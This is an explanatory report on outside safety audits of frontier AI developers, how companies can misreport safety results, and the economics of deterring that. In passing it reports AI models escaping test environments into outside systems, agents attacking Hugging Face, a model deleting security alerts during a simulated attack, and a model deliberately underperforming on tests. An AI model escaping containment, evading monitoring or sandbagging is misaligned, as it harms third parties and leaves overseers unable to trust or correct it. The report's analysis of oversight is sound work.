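# Third-party safety audits of frontier AI developers and whether they deter misreporting

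## What a safety audit of an AI developer is

In a safety audit of an AI developer, someone outside the company with access to non-public information checks what the company says about the dangers of its models and the precautions it takes. This report covers frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that these companies still do much of their safety testing in-house. They also write up the results themselves. An audit gives customers, governments and the public a second account. It may also change what a company is willing to claim, though that effect is much harder to observe.

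### What developers publish

When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that includes results of its safety tests. These might cover whether the model can help someone hack a network or build a biological weapon, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. A safety framework is a standing policy in which the company defines levels of dangerous ability, called thresholds, and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches them. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, the usual procedure is to test a model's abilities first and, if it crosses a threshold, to test whether the safeguards work. Risk reports are newer and more ambitious because the company argues a case in them. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a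 very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

All these documents consist largely of safety claims, which are statements by a developer about a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour, its safeguards, or the company's compliance with its own safety rules. Anyone with an account can test a few of these claims, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but most can't be tested by using the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its result applies in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that, for now, the public and governments "simply have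 to trust what the AI labs say".

Publishing longer reports does not stop a developer from leaving things out. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a report's length does not show whether it is complete, which seems right.

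### Audits and their neighbours

In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's safety claims and reports a conclusion. An academic who tests the public version of a model is not auditing, and neither is a consultant who advises the company in private. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge a company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

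Four other activities are often called audits. One is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit, evaluated the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release and had four business days to do so, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The result of such an evaluation can serve as evidence in an audit, but on its own it doesn't show whether the developer's account of its own tests is true.

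In a red-team exercise, invited testers try to make a model misbehave or to get past a safeguard. In March 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. If all the attacks had failed, that would have been weaker evidence about the systems' security, because another attacker might have succeeded.

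In a compliance review, the reviewer compares an organisation's procedures with a written standard. For example, Anthropic was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI (Plushcap, *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*). A company could have all the right procedures and still publish a misleading test result.

Government inspection differs from all of these because it rests on legal power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The bank does not hire these supervisors and cannot dismiss them.

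### What the auditor may need to see

Much of what bears on a safety claim happens out of sight. Undisclosed activity covers the training, testing, internal use of models and incidents that a developer has not made public. It includes:

- Unreleased models. For a study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, METR saw test scores for models that the company had not released, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).
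- Internal use. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer might deploy certain dangerous systems only inside the company, where no test of public products will find them.
- Training runs. How a company trained a model affects what its later tests mean. If training penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning, clean-looking reasoning is poor evidence of good intentions.
- Failed or repeated tests. A published score looks different once the reader knows how many attempts came before it.
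- Incidents. Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. Anthropic has since disclosed this. Before the disclosure, a reader of its reports could not have allowed for it.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to keep such things secret. Details of how a model might help build a weapon could assist the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, saying the details would show others how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The main reason to use auditors, rather than just ask companies to publish more, is that someone has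 to read the material that should not be made public.

### Correction, assurance and deterrence

An audit can correct honest mistakes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a clear example. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, and nothing in METR's account suggests that this answer was deceitful. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

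An audit can also give outsiders assurance, meaning grounds for believing a claim they cannot check. METR compared the full 2025 report with the redacted version and told the public that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and had, on balance, good reasons for them. An auditor can also withhold assurance. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

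The assurance a review provides depends on what the reviewer could verify. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for successive models, and it had interviewed one employee by the time of publication. A review with these limits is better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate misreporting.

Misreporting means knowingly giving a false picture of safety results through false statements, omissions or selective testing. Deterrence occurs when a developer that could gain from misreporting decides against it because it expects to lose more than it would gain. The developer makes this decision while settling what goes into the system card, before an auditor has found anything. The decision therefore depends on what managers believe about whether the audit will happen, whether the auditor will look at the relevant records, whether she would recognise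 the problem, and what would follow if she did.

An audit's findings are a poor guide to how much it deters misreporting. If an auditor whom nobody expected exposes a false claim after publication, the public learns something important, but the audit did not prevent that claim, and any deterrent effect begins with the company's next report. If managers know a year ahead that an auditor will choose which test records to inspect, she may find nothing wrong year after year, and their expectation of her visit may be the reason. A clean result is therefore consistent with an honest company, one that would have cheated without the audit, or one whose auditor is looking in the wrong place.

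The 2025 review included a small deterrent to misreporting. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers to the checklist, and asked permission to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anyone who gave a misleading answer would have risked being contradicted by colleagues who knew the facts. The deterrent was probably weak, since only one interview took place.

### From model tests to embedded evaluators

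In 2023, outside checking mostly meant testing models, and few people did it. One group was ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. That September it set out the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", an early form of safety framework, which gave outsiders written promises to compare with a company's conduct. In December it became METR, a separate nonprofit. Governments then took up testing, and in November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes reported their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, and testers using jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions, got answers that its safeguards should have blocked. These model tests did not establish whether developers reported their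 own tests truthfully.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. METR's review of an Anthropic report that October was a larger step, because METR examined the company's argument with access to the unredacted text. METR and Anthropic went through several rounds of review and response. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR reviewed further Anthropic risk reports in March and May 2026. These reviews were voluntary, but in June Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, as The Decoder reported.

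The pledges of September 2026 followed a summer of incidents, the worst of which was an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms he offered, including desks, badges, company laptops, direct access to staff, and publication without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would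 also take independent evaluators with employee-level access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse all of Amodei's plan, which also called for coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress.

Developers' progress in granting employee-level access has been uneven. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had this access at Anthropic by mid-October. OpenAI was still finalising contracts that month, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that legislation should cover auditing and embedded evaluators.

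### How large a role auditors should have

The fullest case for auditing is the January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors. It starts from two weaknesses of self-assessment. First, a developer does not fully understand the risks of what it builds, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Second, the developer wants to release the product, so its safety staff may be pressed to narrow their tests or sign off early. An outsider with real access helps with both. The paper also argues that audits would let buyers tell careful developers from careless ones. When buyers cannot do this, careless developers have a market advantage because they can make the same claims while spending less on precautions.

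Their auditors would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. The authors prefer private auditors to complete reliance on government, which they doubt has the expertise or can adapt quickly enough. They concede that audits cost money and that voluntary participation could put responsible firms at a disadvantage. They also concede that the two most rigorous of their four proposed levels of audit, which are meant to catch deception as well as error, are not yet feasible.

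Their evidence is mostly about correction. Government testers in Britain and the United States found problems that developers then fixed before release. Their only claim about deterrence is that the prospect of independent review "may encourage" companies to invest earlier in safeguards, which is a plausible conjecture but not a finding. Some of the authors also work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the demand for such work.

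The Frontier Model Forum gives outsiders a smaller role. Its August 2025 report says they can confirm a developer's own assessment by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, try different methods to see whether the conclusions hold up, and provide expertise the company lacks. The Forum says this work can complement internal safety processes but does not replace them, and the report explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need. Its reasons for caution are that internal teams know their systems best, few outside groups are qualified, and each new person with access to model weights or training data is a security risk.

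This arrangement is sensible for a developer that wants to know whether its tests are good. It is much weaker against a developer with something to hide, because the company decides when to bring in the assessors and how much they examine. The Forum itself notes that documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may not be how they operate. A company that intends to misreport could invite a review of its documents, knowing in advance that the reviewers would see nothing else.

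## How safety results can be misreported, and why

A developer can mislead people about its safety results without writing anything untrue. It can leave out a test, run one badly, or publish accurate results only after customers have adopted the product. The evidence for each method is in different files, so an auditor who asks only for the final test report will miss most of it. In each case, the auditor must also determine whether the misreporting was deliberate or an honest error.

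### False statements and missing tests

Suppose a company writes that it tested a model in a sealed environment, though its engineers know that the environment has a route to the internet. An auditor could use the network settings to prove the statement false, but to prove that anyone knew it was false, the auditor would need dated messages or security reviews that reached the person who made the claim.

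OpenAI's test environment in the Hugging Face attack turned out not to be sealed. In a multistate letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. This is an accusation of carelessness, and if OpenAI believed its own description of the environment, the misreporting was an honest error. California went further in its November 2026 lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

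Leaving out a test with unwelcome results is harder to spot, since nothing in the published document is wrong. To find the omission, an auditor needs a list of every test the company started, including those that staff abandoned, and could check that list against logs of computer use. Some tests do go unfinished for technical reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in web applications, because of infrastructure problems. The gap couldn't have hidden much danger, since the model scored 90% and solving all six missing challenges would have raised that to roughly 92%. Had OpenAI not disclosed a larger gap, the auditor would want to know whether staff dropped the challenges before or after they saw the model's answers.

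### Picking the best run

Test scores vary from run to run, partly by luck, so a developer that runs a test several times and publishes only the best result will make its model look better than it is. The best-documented case of this in AI concerns the general quality of chatbots, not their safety.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data from about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested many variants in private and could then publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate vision leaderboard. They never saw these variants' scores, so nobody outside knows how much Meta gained. To test how much the practice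 could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejects much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may use it. It also says the two scores were within the margin of error, and it estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Its objection to the paper's simulation is a good one, because the result depends on how much variation the authors chose to assume. It may also matter that eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

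The point about the margin of error is a weaker defence than it seems, because a developer that picks its best run is exploiting luck. Singh and colleagues give margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points higher than a single copy on average. New votes gradually remove this advantage on the leaderboard, but a safety result in a system card gets no new votes to correct for luck.

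A lower score on a safety test often makes the developer look better. If a hypothetical model scored above a danger threshold in 70% of runs, one honest test would wrongly clear it 30% of the time. If the company ran the test five times and reported the lowest score, the chance of clearing the model would rise to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A log of the runs would expose this if it included the discarded ones.

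Developers can have good reasons to discard a run, though. In one of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, deleted the alerts and completed the task anyway. OpenAI closed the loophole and ran the exercise again, and the system card's results table lists a failure. Listing a failure is defensible because the company had meant to test something else and described the episode in the text. But someone who reads only the table would miss a success that is arguably better evidence of danger than the intended test.

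### Weak tests and the wrong model

A test can be real and complete but still too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by giving it tools, time, repeated attempts and good instructions. Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model when it gave up. If Irregular had allowed only fifty turns and no restarts, it might have reported that the model was less capable.

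Results also depend on how a developer scores refusals. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or deflected 30% of the questions in one biology test, which lowered its score. OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide the model's capabilities. A company that counted them as failures could make the model look safer with the same data.

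Auditors can ask for the settings of the safety test, and the most useful comparison is with the settings the company used for its commercial benchmarks. If the model had the best tools and plenty of time for the coding scores in the launch announcement, but neither for the test on biological weapons, it is hard to believe that the company lacked the resources. Honest developers also underestimate their models. Someone may find a better elicitation method months later, or the model may hold back on its own. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions. When a model does this, the low score misleads the developer as well as the public.

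Testing one version of a model and releasing another gives a misleading result, however good the test is. Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that the Llama 4 model that topped the Arena was not the one Meta released. To catch this, an auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model file with that of the released one. A mismatch alone would be weak evidence of misreporting, since companies keep adjusting models until shortly before release. OpenAI's outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex while it was attached to earlier models. OpenAI disclosed the substitution, so readers can question its opinion that the newer model was unlikely to change the results much.

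### Moving the threshold

A developer can leave a safety result unaltered but change the consequences it was supposed to have. The most disputed case so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

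OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

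OpenAI denied the violation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company argued that the safeguards apply only when a High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI had explained this reading in a note in the system card, where it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also admitted there that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

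The text partly supports each side. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary that predates the dispute, said a High rating would "probably" lead to misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So at least one careful reader leaned towards the Midas Project's interpretation but still saw room for doubt. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the text left no room for doubt.

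OpenAI published its narrower reading together with the release, after it had decided on the High rating. The reading made a practical difference, because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against that risk. The claim that OpenAI broke its framework or the law is an allegation. When Nolan asked, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a wider pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release, but that is the accuser's own assessment.

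This is also harder to call misreporting than if OpenAI had marked the requirement as met without explanation, because anyone could read the new interpretation and object to it. Internal documents from before the rating might settle the question. If they show that staff had planned for the extra safeguards and dropped the plan once the model scored High, the ambiguity would look like an excuse. If staff had always read the rule narrowly, OpenAI's mistake was to draft it badly.

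### Reporting late

A true report can arrive too late to affect decisions. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. Similarly, if a company publishes a system card well after releasing the model, customers have to decide whether to use the model before they can read the card.

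Timestamps reveal delay by showing when the first alert fired, when an engineer opened a file on the incident, and when a manager learned of it. Some delay is proper, because a company may need time to work out what happened or to let a victim repair a weakness before others learn of it. Delay is suspicious when the file sits untouched until a journalist calls, or until the week after a product launch. OpenAI left itself fewer excuses for delay in September 2026, when it published a policy of leaning towards disclosure even where an incident's significance was uncertain.

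### What a developer gains

A company has a reason to misreport safety results only when reporting them accurately would hurt it. This often happens in practice when a result is close to a threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and building them can delay a launch. A short delay can matter commercially. In November 2024, Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st, according to Singh and colleagues. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to win back its lead in AI coding.

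Safeguards can also reduce revenue after launch by disrupting paying customers' work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24% of the model responses flagged by OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. OpenAI accepts that the monitor will sometimes block harmless work. It chose the higher rating even though a lower one would have avoided some of this disruption, so the incentive to choose a lower rating doesn't always determine the result.

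Developers may also have investors in mind when they report safety results. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody can say how much of that money depends on safety results, but a company that has to delay its next model is likely to attract investors less than one about to start selling it.

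The most damaging consequence of an unfavorable safety result is probably a forced pause. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted two critics who thought a model OpenAI was using internally had already reached that level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical. The company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI reported this finding against its commercial interest, but the same interest would give a company a strong reason to call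 such evidence inconclusive.

### When silence gives a developer away

Several of these methods amount to withholding information, and economists have studied when a firm benefits from doing so. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that a firm does not benefit from silence if it has evidence about its own quality, everyone knows it has that evidence, publishing it costs nothing, and the firm cannot lie.

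Suppose 100 developers have all run the same safety test, with 20 developers at each of the scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers value each developer by the score they expect it to have. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 60, so the developers that scored 80 and 100 would publish. The average among the rest would then be 40, so those that scored 60 would publish too. That would lower the average to 30, and those that scored 40 would also publish. Only the developers that scored 20 would stay silent, and customers could infer their score.

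Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this breaks down when outsiders aren't sure whether the firm has any evidence. Suppose that 50 of the 100 developers have no test result, for innocent reasons, and customers can't tell which. The average quality of these 50 is still 60. The other 50 have results, ten at each score. If the developers with scores of 20 and 40 stay silent, customers can't distinguish them from the untested ones. The silent group then contains 50 developers worth 60 on average, ten worth 20 and ten worth 40, so customers value a silent developer at about 51. A developer with 40 does better by staying silent and one with 60 does better by publishing, so no developer has a reason to change its decision.

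In general, the value V that customers place on a silent developer is

V = [q × m + (1 − q) × F × L] / [q + (1 − q) × F]

where q is the share of developers with no result, m is the average quality of all developers, F is the share of results that developers prefer to withhold, and L is the average of those withheld results. Developers withhold whatever falls below V. With the invented scores above, the outcome depends on q as follows.

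| Developers with no result | Scores that stay hidden | Value of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 of 100 | 20 | 34 |
| 50 of 100 | 20 and 40 | 51 |

The more believable it is that a developer has nothing to report, the more bad news it can hide. Developers that really are untested bear some of the harm, because customers value them at 51 when their average value is 60.

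Safety testing fits Dye's case well because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run, on which versions, or how often. The public learned of Meta's 27 private variants only because researchers looked for them. When OpenAI says it has no robust test for long-range autonomy, nothing suggests that it is hiding a bad result, but a company that was hiding one could say the same thing. Dye was explaining silence about information that isn't a trade secret. AI developers can often cite secrecy or public danger too, so there are more innocent explanations for a missing result.

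An auditor could therefore do a lot of good by confirming only that a test took place, without revealing the score. In the example with 50 untested developers, suppose the auditor publishes the names of those that ran the test. Customers then know that the 20 silent developers on the list are withholding their scores, and value them at 30. Those that scored 40 respond by publishing, which reveals that the rest scored 20. However, the list would also give developers some reason not to test at all.

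The theory assumes that whatever firms publish is true. If a developer that scored 20 could claim 100, customers would have no reason to believe anyone's score and good developers would gain little by publishing, so somebody still has to check the published results. The theory also treats evidence as a single item. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that real firms receive several pieces of news over time, and that a manager deciding whether to release one must consider what she may learn and release later. An AI developer with a mediocre score could therefore have a reason to wait for the next run.

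Rules against partial disclosure can also lead firms to disclose less. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a model by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye in which a manager holds two pieces of relevant information. If the law forbids half-truths, a manager who would have shared one piece may share neither. So if a regulator required any company that published one biology test to publish all of them, companies might publish fewer, unless publishing were compulsory to begin with.

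## When the expected penalty outweighs the gain

A developer willing to publish something false faces a different calculation from one that only withholds results. It has to weigh the gain from the falsehood against the chance of getting caught and the penalty that would follow. The economist Gary Becker set out this calculation in 1968, in a theory of crime that he meant to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary and murder.

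### The basic condition

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than he could by using his time and money in other ways. Offenders in this theory have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. If the offence brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the chance of punishment is p, the value the offender expects is

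p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value he puts on a sum of money. Someone who is risk neutral cares only about the average outcome, so for him the expression comes to Y − p × f.

For a developer, let g be the gain from misreporting and F the penalty. The expected penalty is p × F. An honest report brings neither the gain nor the penalty, so a risk-neutral developer reports truthfully when

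p × F ≥ g, or equivalently p ≥ g / F

Becker's offender pays the fine but keeps the proceeds. If a court also confiscates the gain, misreporting pays g only when nobody catches it. The developer then reports truthfully when (1 − p) × g ≤ p × F, which rearranges to

p ≥ g / (F + g)

An imaginary developer's new model has scored just above a danger threshold (all numbers here are illustrative). Reporting a score below the threshold would let the developer launch without delay, which is worth $100 million. If the false report were detected, fines, lost contracts and other losses would cost it $1.2 billion. The break-even detection probability is 100 / 1,200, or 8.3%. If the $100 million gain were also confiscated, it would be 100 / 1,300, or 7.7%.

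Confiscating the gain makes little difference here because the penalty is already twelve times the gain. It matters much more when penalties are small. If F were only $100 million, a developer that kept its gain would be deterred only if detection were certain, while one that had to hand the gain back would be deterred by a 50% chance of detection. Confiscation is hard to apply, however, because a court would have to work out what an early launch was worth, and the company would have every reason to give a low figure.

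Nobody outside the company knows g very well either. If the same launch were worth $150 million, the break-even probability would be 12.5%. Whether an audit regime deters a developer therefore depends on how much the developer stands to gain at the time. The same expected penalty will deter misreporting in months when little depends on the result, but may fail in the month when a rival is about to launch.

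### Four factors in detection

The p in Becker's condition is the chance that someone finds a given misreport and a penalty follows. When the finding depends on an auditor, several things have to go right, and it helps to separate them:

p = coverage × share examined × sensitivity × follow-through

Coverage is the share of safety-relevant activity included in the audit frame, the list of activities the auditor can choose from. The share examined is the fraction of that frame she has time to check. Sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a misreported item when she examines it, and follow-through is the chance that she then reports it and somebody imposes the penalty.

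Suppose that in the illustrative example 60% of the developer's relevant activity is in the frame and the auditor examines 30% of it. She recognises 70% of the misreported items she examines, and a penalty follows in 80% of those cases. Then

p = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.1008

or about 10.1%, and the expected penalty is $121 million. That exceeds the $100 million gain, so the developer reports truthfully, with $21 million to spare. This leaves leaks aside: an employee, a journalist or an outside researcher might also expose the misreport, which would raise p.

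Because the four factors multiply, a misreport has about a nine in ten chance of going unpunished, even though none of them looks alarmingly low and two look fairly high. The penalty still deters misreporting in this example only because it is so much larger than the gain. If the penalty were $200 million, p would have to be 50%, which would require each factor to be about 84% if all four were equal.

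Raising each factor by ten percentage points while holding the others fixed shows which factor is worth improving. The right-hand column gives the value below which the developer would start to misreport. All figures are illustrative.

| Factor | Value now | Expected penalty after a ten-point rise | Deterrence fails below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | $141 million | 50% |
| Share examined | 30% | $161 million | 25% |
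| Sensitivity | 70% | $138 million | 58% |
| Follow-through | 80% | $136 million | 66% |

A ten-point increase raises the expected penalty most when it goes to the lowest factor, which here is the share of files examined. But the best place to spend money also depends on what ten points cost for each factor. Going from 30% to 40% of the files means a third more work for the auditor every year. If that cost $2 million, each dollar would add about $20 to the expected penalty. If a better-drafted contract could raise follow-through by ten points for $100,000 in legal fees, each dollar would add about $150. These costs are illustrative too, but a regulator should make the same comparison, and cheap improvements to follow-through are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with AI.

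Coverage differs from the other three because it limits p even if the auditor checks everything in the frame, misses nothing, and the court penalizes every violation she finds. In this example, p could not exceed 60%, because she would never see the other 40% of the activity. The 60% is also an average, and a developer that knows where the frame ends can put its misconduct outside it, where p is zero. Similarly, the 30% holds only if the developer can't predict which files the auditor will open.

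### Why a huge penalty cannot replace detection

Auditors are expensive, while raising a statutory penalty costs almost nothing. Becker observed that if offenders are risk neutral, society can save on enforcement by halving p and doubling F, which leaves the deterrent unchanged, and can repeat this until p is close to zero. In the illustrative example, a 1% chance of detection would be enough if the penalty were $10 billion, and a 0.1% chance would be enough if it were $100 billion. Becker suggested that the appeal of these savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught relatively few offenders.

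A company can't lose more than it has, however. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people and firms who could not pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because others bear any damage beyond their assets. In Becker's condition, F has to be replaced by A, the most the developer could pay. For a small developer with $400 million, p would have to be at least 25% to deter a $100 million gain, however large the statutory fine. The richest developers could pay most fines that a legislature would plausibly set, so the limit affects them less often. It still matters for a company that expects to fail if one launch is late, because a fine that would also ruin it adds nothing to its losses.

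Very large penalties also leave no room to punish worse behaviour more severely. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1970) argued that penalties need marginal deterrence, because an offender who already faces the maximum punishment for a minor offence has no reason to stop short of a major one. Suppose that the developer in the illustrative example misreports its score and then considers deleting the test logs. If deletion halves the auditor's sensitivity, p falls to about 5% and the expected penalty to $60 million, which makes the previously unprofitable misreport profitable. The penalty for misreporting with deleted logs would have to be almost $2 billion to make it unprofitable again. A legislature that had already set the maximum penalty for misreporting alone could not impose a higher one for also deleting the logs.

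Auditors and courts also make mistakes. In *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*, Png (1986) pointed out that wrongly punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as surely as letting off the guilty, because what matters to a potential offender is the difference that honesty makes. If w is the chance that an honest developer receives the penalty anyway, the condition becomes

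(p − w) × F ≥ g

With the illustrative figures, a w of 2% is enough to eliminate deterrence, since (0.1008 − 0.02) × $1.2 billion is $97 million. Raising the penalty to $1.24 billion would restore it, but every honest developer would then face an expected loss of about $25 million. Some might respond by publishing fewer safety claims. Png proposed combining higher damages with a subsidy for the activity, which seems unlikely to appeal to voters in this case.

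False accusations are a danger in AI auditing because abandoned tests and underestimated models often have innocent explanations. An auditor who treats every such case as deceit will catch more real deceit but also accuse more honest developers, raising both her sensitivity and w. Dated records of why staff made each decision are worth paying for because they help the auditor tell deceit from innocent behavior.

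Harsher penalties can also be less likely to be imposed. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very high, and that English courts of the period seldom carried out death sentences for lesser crimes. In the illustrative example, tripling the penalty to $3.6 billion would reduce the expected penalty from $121 million to $113 million if the chance of follow-through fell from 80% to 25%. A regulator might well hesitate to impose a ruinous fine over one omitted test, particularly on a company whose models the government uses.

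### Companies are made up of people

The expected penalty can deter a company even if nobody there calculates it by multiplying p by F. Becker wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, which answers part of the objection that companies don't reason this way. People only need to respond in the right direction when the odds or the stakes change, and executives who settle lawsuits and buy insurance do think about risk in roughly these terms.

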